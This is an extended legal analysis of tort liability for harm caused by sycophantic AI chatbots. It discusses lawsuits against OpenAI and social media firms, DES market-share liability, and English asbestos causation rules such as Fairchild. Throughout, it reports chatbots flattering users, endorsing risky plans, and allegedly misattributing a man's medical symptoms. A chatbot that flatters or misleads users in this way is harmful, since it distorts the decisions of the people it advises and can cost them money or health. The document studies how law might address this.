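Meta and Google raised both defences in *K.G.M.* and lost, because Kuhl separated the design of the platforms from the posts on them. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), she held that "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new posts so the user never reaches the end, could be harmful in itself. The companies could still argue to the jury that the posts had caused the harm. Meta maintains that separating design from posts is an improper way around both defences and expects to win on appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn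 'Addiction' Verdict*.

A sycophancy claim doesn't fit Kuhl's distinction well. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts say, but sycophancy lies in the content of the replies. This probably helps the claimant under Section 230, because the company's own model generated the words rather than a third party. It may hurt the claimant under the First Amendment, because making a company pay for an over-encouraging answer would come close to penalising an opinion. A company would also find it awkward to argue both that the replies are its own protected expression and that they are somebody else's content.

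Anne Conway, the judge in *Garcia*, was not persuaded by the speech defence. Futurism reports that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). But she was ruling on an early motion, and because the case settled, no higher court will review her ruling.

### The user's own decision

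A chatbot's advice usually does no harm until a person acts on it. OpenAI relies on this in *Raine* and *Nippon*. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI answered the Raines' claim in November 2025 by arguing that their son's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. In *Nippon*, OpenAI told the judge that whether Dela Torre made appropriate arguments in court was "a question of her actions".

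The company might make this defence by arguing that the user did not rely on the advice, that the user's free choice broke the chain of causation, or that the user shares the blame.

Reliance is a question of fact, and it is hard to prove with sycophantic advice because the chatbot leans towards what the user already favours, which the user might have done anyway. Dela Torre wanted to reopen her settlement before she asked ChatGPT anything. But her lawyer had just told her that she could not, and Nippon can argue that she would have gone no further if ChatGPT had agreed with the lawyer.

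The argument that the user chose freely is weaker when the defendant's whole function is to advise. A solicitor who carelessly recommends a bad settlement can't escape liability by pointing out that the client signed it, because the advice was meant to help the client decide whether to sign. Sharkey notes that some courts have let similar claims against social media companies proceed even though users play a part in their own harm. In one such case, the plaintiff, K.G.M., testified that she used Instagram because she liked what she saw there. Judge Kuhl accepted that this might bear on causation but pointed to other evidence that the platform's features had affected how she continued to use it.

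Shared fault is probably the most realistic of the three in an ordinary case. A user who puts $10,000 into a business without reading its accounts has been careless, whatever a chatbot told her. If she lost it all and a California jury found her 60% to blame, she would recover $4,000. In many other states she would recover nothing, because a claimant who is more at fault than the defendant loses the whole claim. OpenAI's terms would help it argue that a user bears a large share of the blame, because users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

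Dividing blame does not solve the problem of the unknown victim, because the jury divides it only after deciding that the chatbot's bias contributed to this loss. The 60% is the jury's judgment of how badly each side behaved.

### People harmed by someone else's decision

A user's decision can harm people who never talked to the chatbot. They did not accept its terms or choose to rely on it, so the company has little basis for blaming them. But they usually find it harder to prove that the company owed them a duty, and the user is the one who directly harmed them.

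A claim against an AI company can be stronger if the company was warned about the harm. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says a man used ChatGPT to generate defamatory, clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She alleges that she named him to OpenAI, explained what he was doing and asked it to intervene, and that it chose not to. Without such a warning, a company can argue that it didn't know. When a woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

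Nippon's loss is purely financial, and it has not sued in negligence. One of its claims is that OpenAI interfered with its contract with Dela Torre. That wrong does cover financial loss, but the defendant must have known about the contract and intentionally induced the breach. Nippon alleges that OpenAI programs ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that the company can collect their data for training. Even if that is true, intending to keep millions of people talking is very different from intending to make Dela Torre break her settlement with Nippon. A court would also have to decide whether a company "knows" about a contract because a customer has typed its details into a chatbot.

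Liability seems even less likely when the harm is spread across third parties. If sycophantic chatbots make people slightly less willing to apologise, as Cheng and colleagues found, those harmed include everyone who would otherwise have received an apology. They would have no legally recognised injury, and most would not know that a chatbot was involved.

### Why the severe cases are easier to prove

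The suits against OpenAI have their own problems of causation, but their victims are known. Winters can point to particular replies, a particular illness and six weeks of symptoms that, he says, ChatGPT attributed to something else. A court can ask what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to see a doctor. In *K.G.M.*, jurors had to answer on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) whether YouTube's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." An expert had testified that features such as autoplay could cause this kind of harm. The jurors also had evidence specific to K.G.M., including her own account of what those features did to her and her mother's statement that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known of the dangers.

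In a diffuse case, even wrongdoing may be hard to identify in any one conversation. Telling a man with the symptoms of an embolism to rest in a recliner is plainly bad advice. Ramakrishnan would let such a claim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model had clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. But when a chatbot calls a mediocre business plan "promising", a careful human adviser might have used the same word. A claimant can perhaps prove a design defect by showing that the model's advice changes with what the user seems to want when the facts stay the same, as Stanford Law School's article suggests. She would still have to show that the defect affected the advice she received and that this advice changed what she did.

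Cost also keeps smaller claims out of court. A family that has lost a son, or a man who nearly died and lost his career, can attract specialist lawyers. Someone who lost $10,000 probably can't, because expert evidence on how a language model behaves could cost more than that.

The lawsuits that reach court are therefore a poor sample of the harm. They may also misdirect the pressure on companies. A company that lost *Raine* and *Winters* could respond by making its chatbot much more careful about suicide and medical emergencies while leaving it as flattering as before about careers, quarrels and investments.

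## Could AI companies be charged by market share, as DES makers were?

In the DES cases, some US courts made drug companies pay for cancers although nobody could show which company had made the pills responsible. They applied market-share liability, under which each maker of an interchangeable product pays in proportion to its share of sales. The rule helped DES claimants because they knew what had injured them and lacked only the name of the maker. Chatbot users usually know the maker but can't show that the chatbot injured them. Market-share liability doesn't solve that problem, although damages look easy to divide among the handful of companies that supply most of the chatbots people use.

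### The drug and the missing records

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic substance that mimics the hormone oestrogen. British researchers created it in 1937 and never patented it. From 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell it for preventing miscarriages. The FDA banned that use in 1971, after studies linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it. By then about 300 companies had made DES, according to New York's chief judge, Wachtler (1989), in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*. Their pills all had the same chemical composition, and pharmacists usually filled a prescription with whatever they had on hand.

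Sandra Smith, whose case the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1990, could not find out which company had made the DES her mother took. Her mother took it every day while pregnant in 1953. She got it from a Chicago clinic that stored drugs by number, so her prescription said only "Tab 98". Doctors found Smith's cancer in 1978. By the time she sued, her mother's doctor and the person who bought the clinic's drugs had both died, and the law had required manufacturers to keep records for only five years. Smith knew the colour, size and dose of the tablets, but 81 companies had sold DES in that dose. Twelve of the companies she sued showed that the tablets could not have been theirs. Eight others remained in the case, and nobody knew whether any of them had made the tablets.

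A DES daughter could hope to prove that the drug had caused her cancer. The companies disputed the link, but the disease was so rare in other young women that her having it was strong evidence for the link.

### From two hunters to two hundred companies

California's solution began with *Summers v. Tice*, a case about a hunting accident. In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. When a bird flew up between them, both men carelessly fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. As in the later Canadian case *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), nobody could tell which man had fired the shot. Justice Carter (1948) held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it, because otherwise both might escape liability and Summers would get nothing.

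Judith Sindell, a DES daughter, wanted the same court to treat drug companies like the hunters. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980), writing for four of the seven judges, declined. Summers had sued everyone who could have shot him, but only five of the companies that had made DES, about 200 by Mosk's count, were before the court. It was quite possible that none of the five had made the pills Sindell's mother took. Mosk also rejected the argument that the companies had acted together. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but companies in most industries do that.

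Mosk instead measured the chance that a company had made the pills by its share of sales. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If they proved it, there would be only a 10% chance that a lawsuit against those companies would miss the actual maker. Mosk therefore held that a claimant who sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug did not have to identify which company had made the pills her mother took. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

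Suppose 1,000 women each have $100,000 of damages, and one company sold 10% of the DES. With perfect records, that company would pay $100,000 to each of the roughly 100 women its pills had injured. Without records, it would pay $10,000 to each of the 1,000, for the same total of about $10 million. It would pay many women it never harmed, but across all the cases it would pay for about as much injury as it caused.

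Mosk did not say how large a share was substantial, but he required less than the 75 to 80% that a law review article had suggested. He returned to the question in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), where the court held that 10% of national sales was not a substantial share.

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), Justice Mosk, this time writing for a unanimous court, held that the claimant bears the share of companies that have closed or that she cannot sue. Liability is several, which means that each company owes only its own share. If the companies in the case sold 70% of the DES, the claimant recovers 70% of her damages. The court refused to scale the shares up to 100%, because companies would then be paying for other companies' pills. It also barred fraud claims based on market share, since fraud depends on what a particular company knew. A chatbot user would face the same obstacle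 if she claimed that AI companies had deceived her about how neutral their advice was.

### Other ways to divide the bill

Wisconsin's highest court agreed that DES daughters deserved a remedy but thought market shares too hard to prove. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co*, Justice Callow (1984) wrote that the alternative to a remedy was to let possibly negligent companies escape liability to an innocent person. The court told juries to divide the damages according to how much each company had contributed to the risk. They could consider its market share, but also whether it had tested the drug or warned anyone. In the same year, Washington's highest court presumed that the companies in a case had equal market shares until they proved otherwise, which could be harsh on a small company that had lost its sales records.

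New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending, and Wachtler wanted a rule that courts could apply to all of them. He chose to divide liability by each company's share of the national market. He admitted that the result would not match the harm each company had done in New York, but he based the rule on blame, reasoning that each company had exposed the public to risk in proportion to its national sales. He therefore thought a company should pay even if it could prove that it had not made the pills that injured the claimant. Letting a company escape liability because its pill had a memorable shape would be "merely a windfall". Judge Mollen disagreed and would not have held companies with such proof liable.

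In October 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court instead held that a DES daughter could recover her whole loss from any one company that had wrongfully sold the drug at the relevant time, unless the company proved that its pills were not the cause. That company could then seek contributions from the others, so the companies rather than the daughter bore the risk that some of them had gone bankrupt.

| Place | How the court divided liability | Could a company escape by proving the pills were not its own? | Could the claimant recover in full? |
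|---|---|---|---|
| California | By market share | Yes | Only if every maker was in the case |
| Washington | Equally, unless a company proved a smaller share | Yes | Often |
| Wisconsin | By contribution to the risk, as the jury judged it | Yes | Yes |
| New York | By share of the national market | No | Only if every maker was in the case |
| Netherlands | Each company owed the whole | Yes | Yes |

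### Why other courts refused

Sandra Smith lost her case in Illinois, where the judges called market-share liability too great a departure from existing law, as courts in Iowa and Missouri had done. Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* cites a 2005 survey of US law that found that at most twenty jurisdictions had decided the issue and nine had rejected the rule.

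The main objection is that a company may have to pay for harm it did not cause. A company with 10% of the market probably did not make a given claimant's pills, and under the but-for test it would owe her nothing. Justice Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, complained that a company was now "fair game if it happens to be engaged in a similar business". Fischer (1981), in *Products Liability*, gives the example of a passer-by hit by a tree that lightning brings down, and a railway company that has carelessly failed to fit a whistle to its locomotive. Making the railway pay would compensate the man and encourage it to buy whistles, but the missing whistle had nothing to do with his injuries. Requiring proof of causation limits liability, and without that limit a railway might stop running trains because it had to pay for such injuries.

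But DES makers differed from the railway because they all sold the drug that injured these women. Geistfeld argues that a DES claimant proves causation in the ordinary way, but against the companies as a group. No company should then escape liability merely by pointing to the others, and each should pay only for its own part. This argument defends California's rule well when most of the makers are in court. It is harder to apply to New York's rule, which makes a company pay even if it proves that it didn't cause the injury.

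A more practical complaint was that nobody could find the sales figures. A trial judge in Los Angeles spent more than four weeks examining the DES market and concluded that the data did not exist. The Illinois court feared that juries would choose percentages arbitrarily. In Smith's case, 63 of the 81 possible makers had never been in court.

Richardson also thought the rule unfair to other injured people. Someone who knows which company hurt her gets nothing if it is bankrupt, while a DES daughter who doesn't know can collect from the surviving companies. *Brown* later reduced this advantage in California, because claimants there cannot recover the bankrupt companies' shares of the damages.

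The Missouri court objected that market-share liability would discourage drug research and do little for safety, because every company would face liability however careful it had been. There was some evidence that lawsuits affect the supply of medicines. In *Brown*, Mosk noted that the price of one vaccine had risen from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 was for an insurance reserve. But that happened under ordinary liability rules, so it can't show how much market-share liability would add.

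### Brake pads and lead paint

Wachtler called DES "a singular case", and most later courts treated it as one. The claimant could prove that the drug had injured her. She alleged, and would have to prove, that all the companies had acted wrongfully. Their pills were interchangeable and carried the same risk, and it was not her fault that she could not identify the maker. Claimants who tried to use the rule for other products usually failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

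Courts have usually refused to divide liability for asbestos by market share because the products were not equally dangerous. Ohio's highest court refused in 1987 because asbestos products contained different amounts of the mineral, so a company's sales did not indicate how much danger it had created. A California appeal court made an exception for brake pads in *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992). The pads all contained the same type of asbestos fibre, at 40 to 60% of their weight, and the court held that products did not need to be identical if their risks were nearly equal.

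The Wisconsin Supreme Court went further in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a boy's claim against the makers of white lead pigment used in old house paint. The companies argued that pigment, unlike DES, had varied from maker to maker, but the court extended its DES rule to them. A dissenting judge objected that this made Wisconsin the only state with collective liability in such cases, and that some companies might pay for injuries they could not have caused.

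Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* (2021) reports that claimants filed about 170 lawsuits, and that the first three to reach trial produced a $6 million judgment in 2019. A federal appeal court reversed it in 2021, partly because the trial judge had applied the rule to companies that made lead paint as well as to those that made the pigment. By then the state's legislature had narrowed the rule for later cases to claimants who have no other remedy and whose injuries come from a product that is "chemically and physically identical" whoever makes it and that comes in generic packaging. The packaging requirement would exclude a chatbot that displays its maker's name.

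### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

Most claims over sycophancy would fail the first condition, a proven injury. In the example with 100,000 users, the company had 100% of the market, but the investor's claim still failed because she could not show that its bias had caused her loss. Market-share liability would not have helped her, since a DES claimant had to prove that the drug caused her cancer before a court would divide the damages among the manufacturers.

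The source of AI advice can also usually be identified. Chatbots commonly save conversations to the user's account, and a court can order the company to hand over its own copy. Someone who has lost the conversation will probably still remember which app she used. More of the evidence should also survive, because bad decisions tend to show their effects within months or years, whereas DES daughters fell ill decades after their mothers took the pills. If a user had deliberately deleted the only record, a company could argue that the missing evidence was her own fault.

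Chatbots are less alike than DES pills or even brake pads. Models differ in how sycophantic they are, and a single company's model can change from one month to the next, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Under *Wheeler*, a court might still group models that had similar error rates on the same kind of question, but someone would have to measure those rates first.

The differences between models also make it harder to show that every company did wrong. All the DES makers sold the same drug for the same unsafe purpose, but a company that has worked hard to make its chatbot frank may have done nothing wrong. It is like a third hunter who kept his gun pointed at the ground, and *Summers* is no reason to charge him, even if nobody can tell which of the other two fired the pellet. A claimant would therefore have to prove a defect in each company's model separately, which multiplies the cost of a claim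 that may be worth only $10,000.

### When the source really is unknown

Some AI products resemble "Tab 98". Suppose a budgeting app uses models from three developers, sends each question to whichever is cheapest, and keeps no record of which one replied. The user knows the name of the app but can't find out who made the model that encouraged her to cash in her pension. If she could prove that she would have kept her pension without the biased advice, and that all three models had a similar defect, her claim against the developers would look much like a DES claim. But she could also sue the company behind the app, which chose the models and kept no records. A court would probably see little need for a special rule unless that company was bankrupt or had a good defence of its own.

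Openly published models come closest to the identical formula that DES makers shared. Any company can download one and run it, much as any company could make an unpatented drug. But the copies stop being identical once companies add their own instructions or training. If the defect is in the published model itself, its developer is known, so a claimant could try suing the developer without having to choose among the companies that run the copies.

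People who consult several assistants about one decision might also lose track of the source. If a man acted on a single reply and can't remember which of three chatbots gave it, he is in much the same position as Summers. More often, though, all three will have agreed with him, each making him a little surer, so all three contributed to the decision. Market share would be a strange way to divide responsibility among them, because it reflects what other people use rather than how much each reply influenced him.

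### Weighting the shares by risk

If a court did need to divide liability among AI companies, share of use alone would be a poor basis. Market share worked for DES because one company's pill was as dangerous as another's of the same dose. Geistfeld argues that liability should depend on the risk each defendant wrongfully created, which need not match its market share. For chatbots, a court could multiply each company's share of use by its excess error, which is how much more often users made bad decisions than they would have with the advice the chatbot should have given.

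Suppose 10,000 people each consult one of three assistants about the same kind of decision.

| Assistant | Share of use | Excess error (percentage points) | Extra bad decisions | Share of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 60 | 23% |
| B | 30% | 4 | 120 | 46% |
| C | 10% | 8 | 80 | 31% |

Assistant A has 6,000 users, and 1% of them, or 60 people, make a bad decision they would otherwise have avoided. The same calculation gives 120 people for B and 80 for C, and each company's share of liability is its share of the total of 260. If liability depended on usage alone, A's maker would pay 60% of the damages despite causing only 23% of the harm. With risk weighting, a user who proved that one of the three assistants caused her a $10,000 loss, but not which one, would collect about $2,300 from A's maker, $4,600 from B's and $3,100 from C's. If account records showed that she had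 never used C, a court following California's approach would drop C's maker from the case, and the makers of A and B would owe one third and two thirds of her loss, respectively.

Weighting by risk also answers much of the Missouri court's objection about incentives. Suppose C's maker halves C's excess error to 4 points, which prevents 40 bad decisions. If only usage counted, the maker would pay for a tenth of all the extra bad decisions, so its share would fall only from 26 decisions to 22, and its competitors would get most of the saving. With risk weighting, it would pay for 40 decisions instead of 80.

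The difficulty is measuring each model's risk. AI companies have far better records of use than the DES makers had of sales, but the DES courts never had to work out whether one company's pills were more dangerous than another's. Small errors in measuring risk could greatly change a company's liability. If A's true excess error were 2 points instead of 1, its share would rise from 23% to 37.5%. Researchers would need about 25,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad decisions from 20% to 21%, and they might have to repeat the experiment for every kind of advice and every new version of the model.

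Even perfect measurements would only divide the bill among the companies. They would not identify the 260 people whom the companies ought to pay.

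## Could raising the risk be enough, as in asbestos cases?

English courts let some people with an asbestos cancer recover full damages from an employer that probably didn't cause it. The claimant has to prove only that the employer carelessly exposed them to a significant amount of asbestos, because that raised their risk of the disease. The same rule would help the investor in the savings example, where there is a 13% chance that the chatbot's bias caused her loss. But judges created the rule for a disease whose origin scientists cannot trace, and they have refused almost every attempt to use it for anything else.

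### Why nobody can trace a mesothelioma

Asbestos causes all or nearly all cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that is always fatal. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips summarised what scientists knew about how it starts. A cell probably has to undergo six or seven genetic mutations to become malignant, and asbestos fibres may play a part in any of them. The first malignant cell typically appears at least 30 years after exposure. Inhaling more fibres increases the risk, but once the cancer has started, further exposure does not make it worse.

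Suppose a man worked for ten years at each of two firms, and both carelessly exposed him to the same amount of asbestos. Fibres from the first firm, the second, or both may have made him fatally ill, and doctors can't say which is most likely. He therefore can't prove, for either firm, that he would probably have stayed healthy without its asbestos. Under the but-for test neither firm is liable, even though asbestos from at least one of them caused his illness.

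In the High Court case *Rehman v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2026), a barrister imagined cameras filming a man's entire working life and scientists monitoring his working conditions throughout. Even with these records, the man would be no closer to proving which asbestos fibres caused his cancer.

### Adding to the harm, or only to the risk

English law has two alternatives to the but-for test, which claimants often confuse. A claimant relying on *material contribution to damage* must prove that the defendant's wrongdoing caused part of the harm, while one relying on *material increase in risk* must prove only that it made the harm more likely.

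Material contribution comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A foundry worker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and his employer could not have prevented it. The rest came from grinders, and the employer was at fault for that dust because it had let the extraction system clog. All the dust he inhaled contributed to the disease, so the grinder dust had done some of the damage. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the employer liable without requiring the worker to prove that he would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammer's dust.

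Lawyers call pneumoconiosis a divisible disease because it gets worse as the victim breathes more dust. The employer in *Bonnington* paid for the whole illness because it never argued that the damages should be divided. Courts have since divided the damages for such diseases, so an employer responsible for a quarter of the dust would pay for roughly a quarter of the illness.

*McGhee v National Coal Board*, decided in the early 1970s, went further. Mr McGhee developed dermatitis after working in a dusty brick kiln. His employer was at fault only for failing to provide a shower, not for the dust itself, so he cycled home covered in dust and sweat. The medical experts agreed that washing would have reduced his risk, but they couldn't say by how much. The dust might already have triggered the disease at work, in which case a shower would have made no difference. He won anyway, and most lawyers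 now accept that the judges treated adding to the risk as if it were adding to the disease.

*Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023) shows why the difference matters. Mr Holmes had worked with a toxic solvent and developed Parkinson's disease. In a passage that *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025) reproduces, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith imagined a man who starts with 100 units of a certain kind of brain cell and falls ill after losing 70 of them. If the solvent destroyed 35 units, a court could easily find that it contributed to the disease. If it destroyed one, the answer is less obvious. In the real case, nobody could say whether it had destroyed none, 70 or some number in between. The Court of Appeal accepted that material contribution can apply to an indivisible disease, one whose severity does not depend on the dose, and that anyone who contributes to such a disease is liable for all of it.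 But Mr Holmes lost because he could not show that the solvent had contributed to his disease.

### From Fairchild to an 18% increase

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords heard three mesothelioma claims. Each victim had worked for several employers that had wrongly exposed him to asbestos, and the Court of Appeal had rejected all three claims because nobody could prove which employer's asbestos was responsible. Lord Bingham accepted that it could be unjust to make an employer pay for a cancer it might not have caused, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victims with nothing, since only a breach of duty could have caused their illness and the limits of science kept them from proving whose. The judges held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable.

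As the High Court recounts, Lord Rodger set limits on when raising the risk is enough. It must be "inherently impossible" for the claimant to prove exactly how the injury came about. The defendant must have raised the risk to this particular claimant, not just to a group that includes the claimant. And the injury must have been caused by the same agent that was involved in the wrongdoing, or at least by one that works in substantially the same way.

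In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that a claim could succeed even if other exposures were nobody's fault or the claimant had caused them himself. But each defendant would now pay only for its share of the risk. Suppose a widow's damages are £200,000, and three employers were responsible for 60%, 30% and 10% of her husband's asbestos exposure. If the first two have gone bankrupt, she would receive only £20,000 under *Barker*, from the third.

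Parliament reversed that within three months, in section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. The third employer now owes the widow the full £200,000 and has to pursue the others itself. But section 3 applies only to mesothelioma, so if an English court extended *Fairchild* to another kind of harm, it would start from *Barker*'s division by share of risk.

*Sienkiewicz* addressed how small an increase in risk could be and still lead to liability. Enid Costello was an office worker at Greif's steel drum factory from 1966 to 1984. Manufacturing released asbestos dust, and her job took her all over the site, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif*. She died of mesothelioma in 2006. Everybody breathes a little asbestos from the air, and the trial judge found that the factory had increased her total exposure by only 18%. Greif argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled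 her exposure. The judges rejected that argument and left it to the trial judge in each case to decide whether an exposure was large enough to matter, the New Law Journal reported.

If risk rises in step with exposure, an 18% increase means that about 15% of people with Mrs Costello's history and disease would have the disease because of the factory (18 out of every 118). In the savings example, the bias increases bad choices by 15%, and the chance that it caused a given investor's loss is 13%. The two cases are almost the same statistically, but Mrs Costello's estate could recover in full while the investor gets nothing. To justify that difference, an English judge would have to rely on the kind of harm and the kind of ignorance involved.

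### Five possible causes of a baby's blindness

*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) is the case usually cited against extending the rule. Hospital staff negligently gave too much oxygen to a baby born three months early, and he developed an eye condition that blinded him. Excess oxygen can cause the condition, but premature babies can also develop it for at least four other reasons. All of them applied to him, and the experts could not say what had caused his blindness.

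The Court of Appeal had found for the boy on the principle that anyone who carelessly creates a risk is liable if that kind of injury follows. The House of Lords rejected that principle. Brick dust was the only possible cause in *McGhee*, but the boy's injury had five possible causes, and failing to prevent one of them was no evidence of which had caused it. Lord Phillips later said in *Sienkiewicz* that the Court of Appeal's principle "fundamentally rewrote the law of causation", and he suspected that the Lords rejected it partly for fear of opening the floodgates.

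A *Fairchild* claim can also fail when there is only one agent. *Rehman* involved 23 claims by relatives of care home residents who had died of Covid in the first wave. They blamed the homes' precautions and government policies that did not require homes to isolate new residents without symptoms. The claimants accepted that they could not show who had infected any of the residents.

Master Davison, the judge, struck out the Covid claims in January 2026. The relatives couldn't rely on *Bonnington*, because more virus in the air raises the risk of infection, and they couldn't prove that virus for which the defendants were to blame had infected any resident. They couldn't rely on *Fairchild* either, because their difficulty was "lack of evidence" rather than scientific impossibility. Other Covid claimants may be able to prove their cases in the ordinary way. Workers at a chicken factory, for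 example, had been allowed to continue a claim based on a sudden surge of infections among people who worked shoulder to shoulder, at least one of whom lived and travelled alone.

### How American courts measure exposure

US courts face the same uncertainty in asbestos cases, but they usually ask whether a defendant's product was a "substantial factor" in the disease. They disagree about how much a claimant has to show.

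The most widely used test, which lawyers call the frequency, regularity and proximity test, comes from *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), a federal appeal decision about a shipyard worker. The claimant needs evidence of working near a particular company's asbestos product, regularly and over an extended period. Evidence that the product was somewhere in the yard isn't enough.

Claimants have to prove less in California. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant need not prove that fibres from a particular product started the cancer. The claimant need only show that, to a reasonable medical probability, the product was a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos the victim inhaled, and therefore in the risk of cancer. This is close to *Fairchild*, although the California court presented it as a way of proving causation rather than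 as an exception to the need to prove it. The court refused to shift the burden of proof to the companies, although it had shifted the burden to the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*.

Texas requires asbestos claimants to show roughly how much asbestos they were exposed to from each defendant. In *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court overturned an award to a brake mechanic with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, because he had shown that he inhaled some asbestos from the company's brake pads but not roughly how much. *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014) applied the same requirement to mesothelioma. The claimant did not have to pass a strict but-for test, but without direct proof of causation he also needed studies showing that such a dose more than doubled the risk.

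These disagreements come from a dispute about whether every exposure counts. Experts for claimants often testify that each exposure contributed to the disease, because fibres act cumulatively and nobody has found a safe level. Companies reply that this would give a man who once changed a brake pad as good a claim against the pad's maker as a man who spent thirty years in an asbestos mill. The Texas judges also saw a contradiction in treating any workplace exposure as a cause while ignoring the asbestos that everyone breathes. Both sides have a point, because even the smallest exposure can't be ruled out, but that doesn't show that it mattered.

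A sycophancy claimant would have better records of exposure than most asbestos workers. Her chatbot account might show that she discussed the investment on eleven evenings, the last an hour before she sent the money. That would be good evidence of frequency, regularity and proximity. Her expert could add that each agreeable reply made her a little more confident, as in Batista and Griffiths's model.

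But nobody has shown that more flattery means more risk of harm, as more exposure to asbestos does. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot influenced choices less when they made it more sycophantic, and Naveed and Fain's four versions changed people's opinions about equally often. A Texas court could reasonably question whether an expert who counted a chatbot's compliments had measured the user's exposure to a risk.

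### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but lawyers expect judges to take it seriously, partly because so few AI cases have reached the courts.

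The Taskforce thinks the but-for test will work for most AI harms. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reads the Taskforce's statement as seeing no reason why courts could not use either material increase in risk or material contribution where that test fails. Other lawyers' accounts suggest that the statement is less confident about material increase in risk. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) attaches the words "no reason in principle" only to material contribution. On *Fairchild*, the statement says that if AI's "black box" workings make it impossible to show what would otherwise have happened, this "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way" (quoted in Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although the Taskforce notes that some people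 argue they should. Most losses from biased advice are financial, so a judge willing to apply *Fairchild* to them would first have to extend it beyond personal injury.

Opaque software is also only part of the problem with sycophancy. Even if a company could explain exactly why its model flattered a user, that explanation would not show whether she would have invested without the flattery. That depends on how she made her decision, which is outside the Taskforce's concern with opaque software.

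The material contribution rule looks more promising at first. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together take the pollution past a threshold. The rule matters even more if there is a third plant and any two would have been enough to pass the threshold, because no single plant's waste was necessary and all three would escape liability under the but-for test.

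The same could happen with three biased chatbots. Suppose a man resigns after all three endorse his plan, and he would have resigned if any two had. Removing one chatbot's bias would not have changed his decision, but he would have kept his job if none had been biased. If he could prove this, and that each company was at fault, the Taskforce's reasoning would help him, and English courts would not need to rely on *Fairchild*.

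Most users are not in his position, because the other influences on them involve no wrongdoing. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce's version of material contribution covers only cases with several wrongdoers whose combined conduct was necessary for the harm. Neither a brother's encouragement to invest nor the investor's own optimism is wrongdoing. *Bonnington* did allow a claim where some of the dust came from no one's wrongdoing, but the dust from the employer's breach had certainly helped to produce the disease.

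The courts disagree about how widely material contribution should apply. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce relies on a recent Supreme Court endorsement of it as a general principle. But in 2025 the Court of Appeal kept it within narrow limits in a negligence claim over a man's suicide. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) treats that decision as a check on lawyers who use the rule in place of the but-for test. *Holmes* also left open what should happen when an indivisible injury has more causes than were needed to produce it, or several innocent ones. A chatbot user who already had plenty of encouragement would raise both questions.

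### One nudge among several

Take one of the 23,000 people who lost $10,000 in a friend's business. She liked the idea before she asked anyone. Her brother was enthusiastic, she found articles online about similar businesses that had done well, and the chatbot called her plan promising. Assume that the company was at fault for the chatbot's bias and that the law compensates her kind of loss.

The investor's lawyer would compare her to Mrs Costello. Encouragement from a chatbot, a brother and a website all acts on her confidence in the plan. That resembles dust from several sources, and Lord Rodger gave the example of different dusts that cause an injury in the same way. It would not matter that most of the encouragement was innocent, since most of Mrs Costello's asbestos exposure came from the general atmosphere. Nor would it matter that some came from the investor herself, because Lord Hoffmann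 said in *Barker* that exposure caused by the claimant was irrelevant to whether the exception applied.

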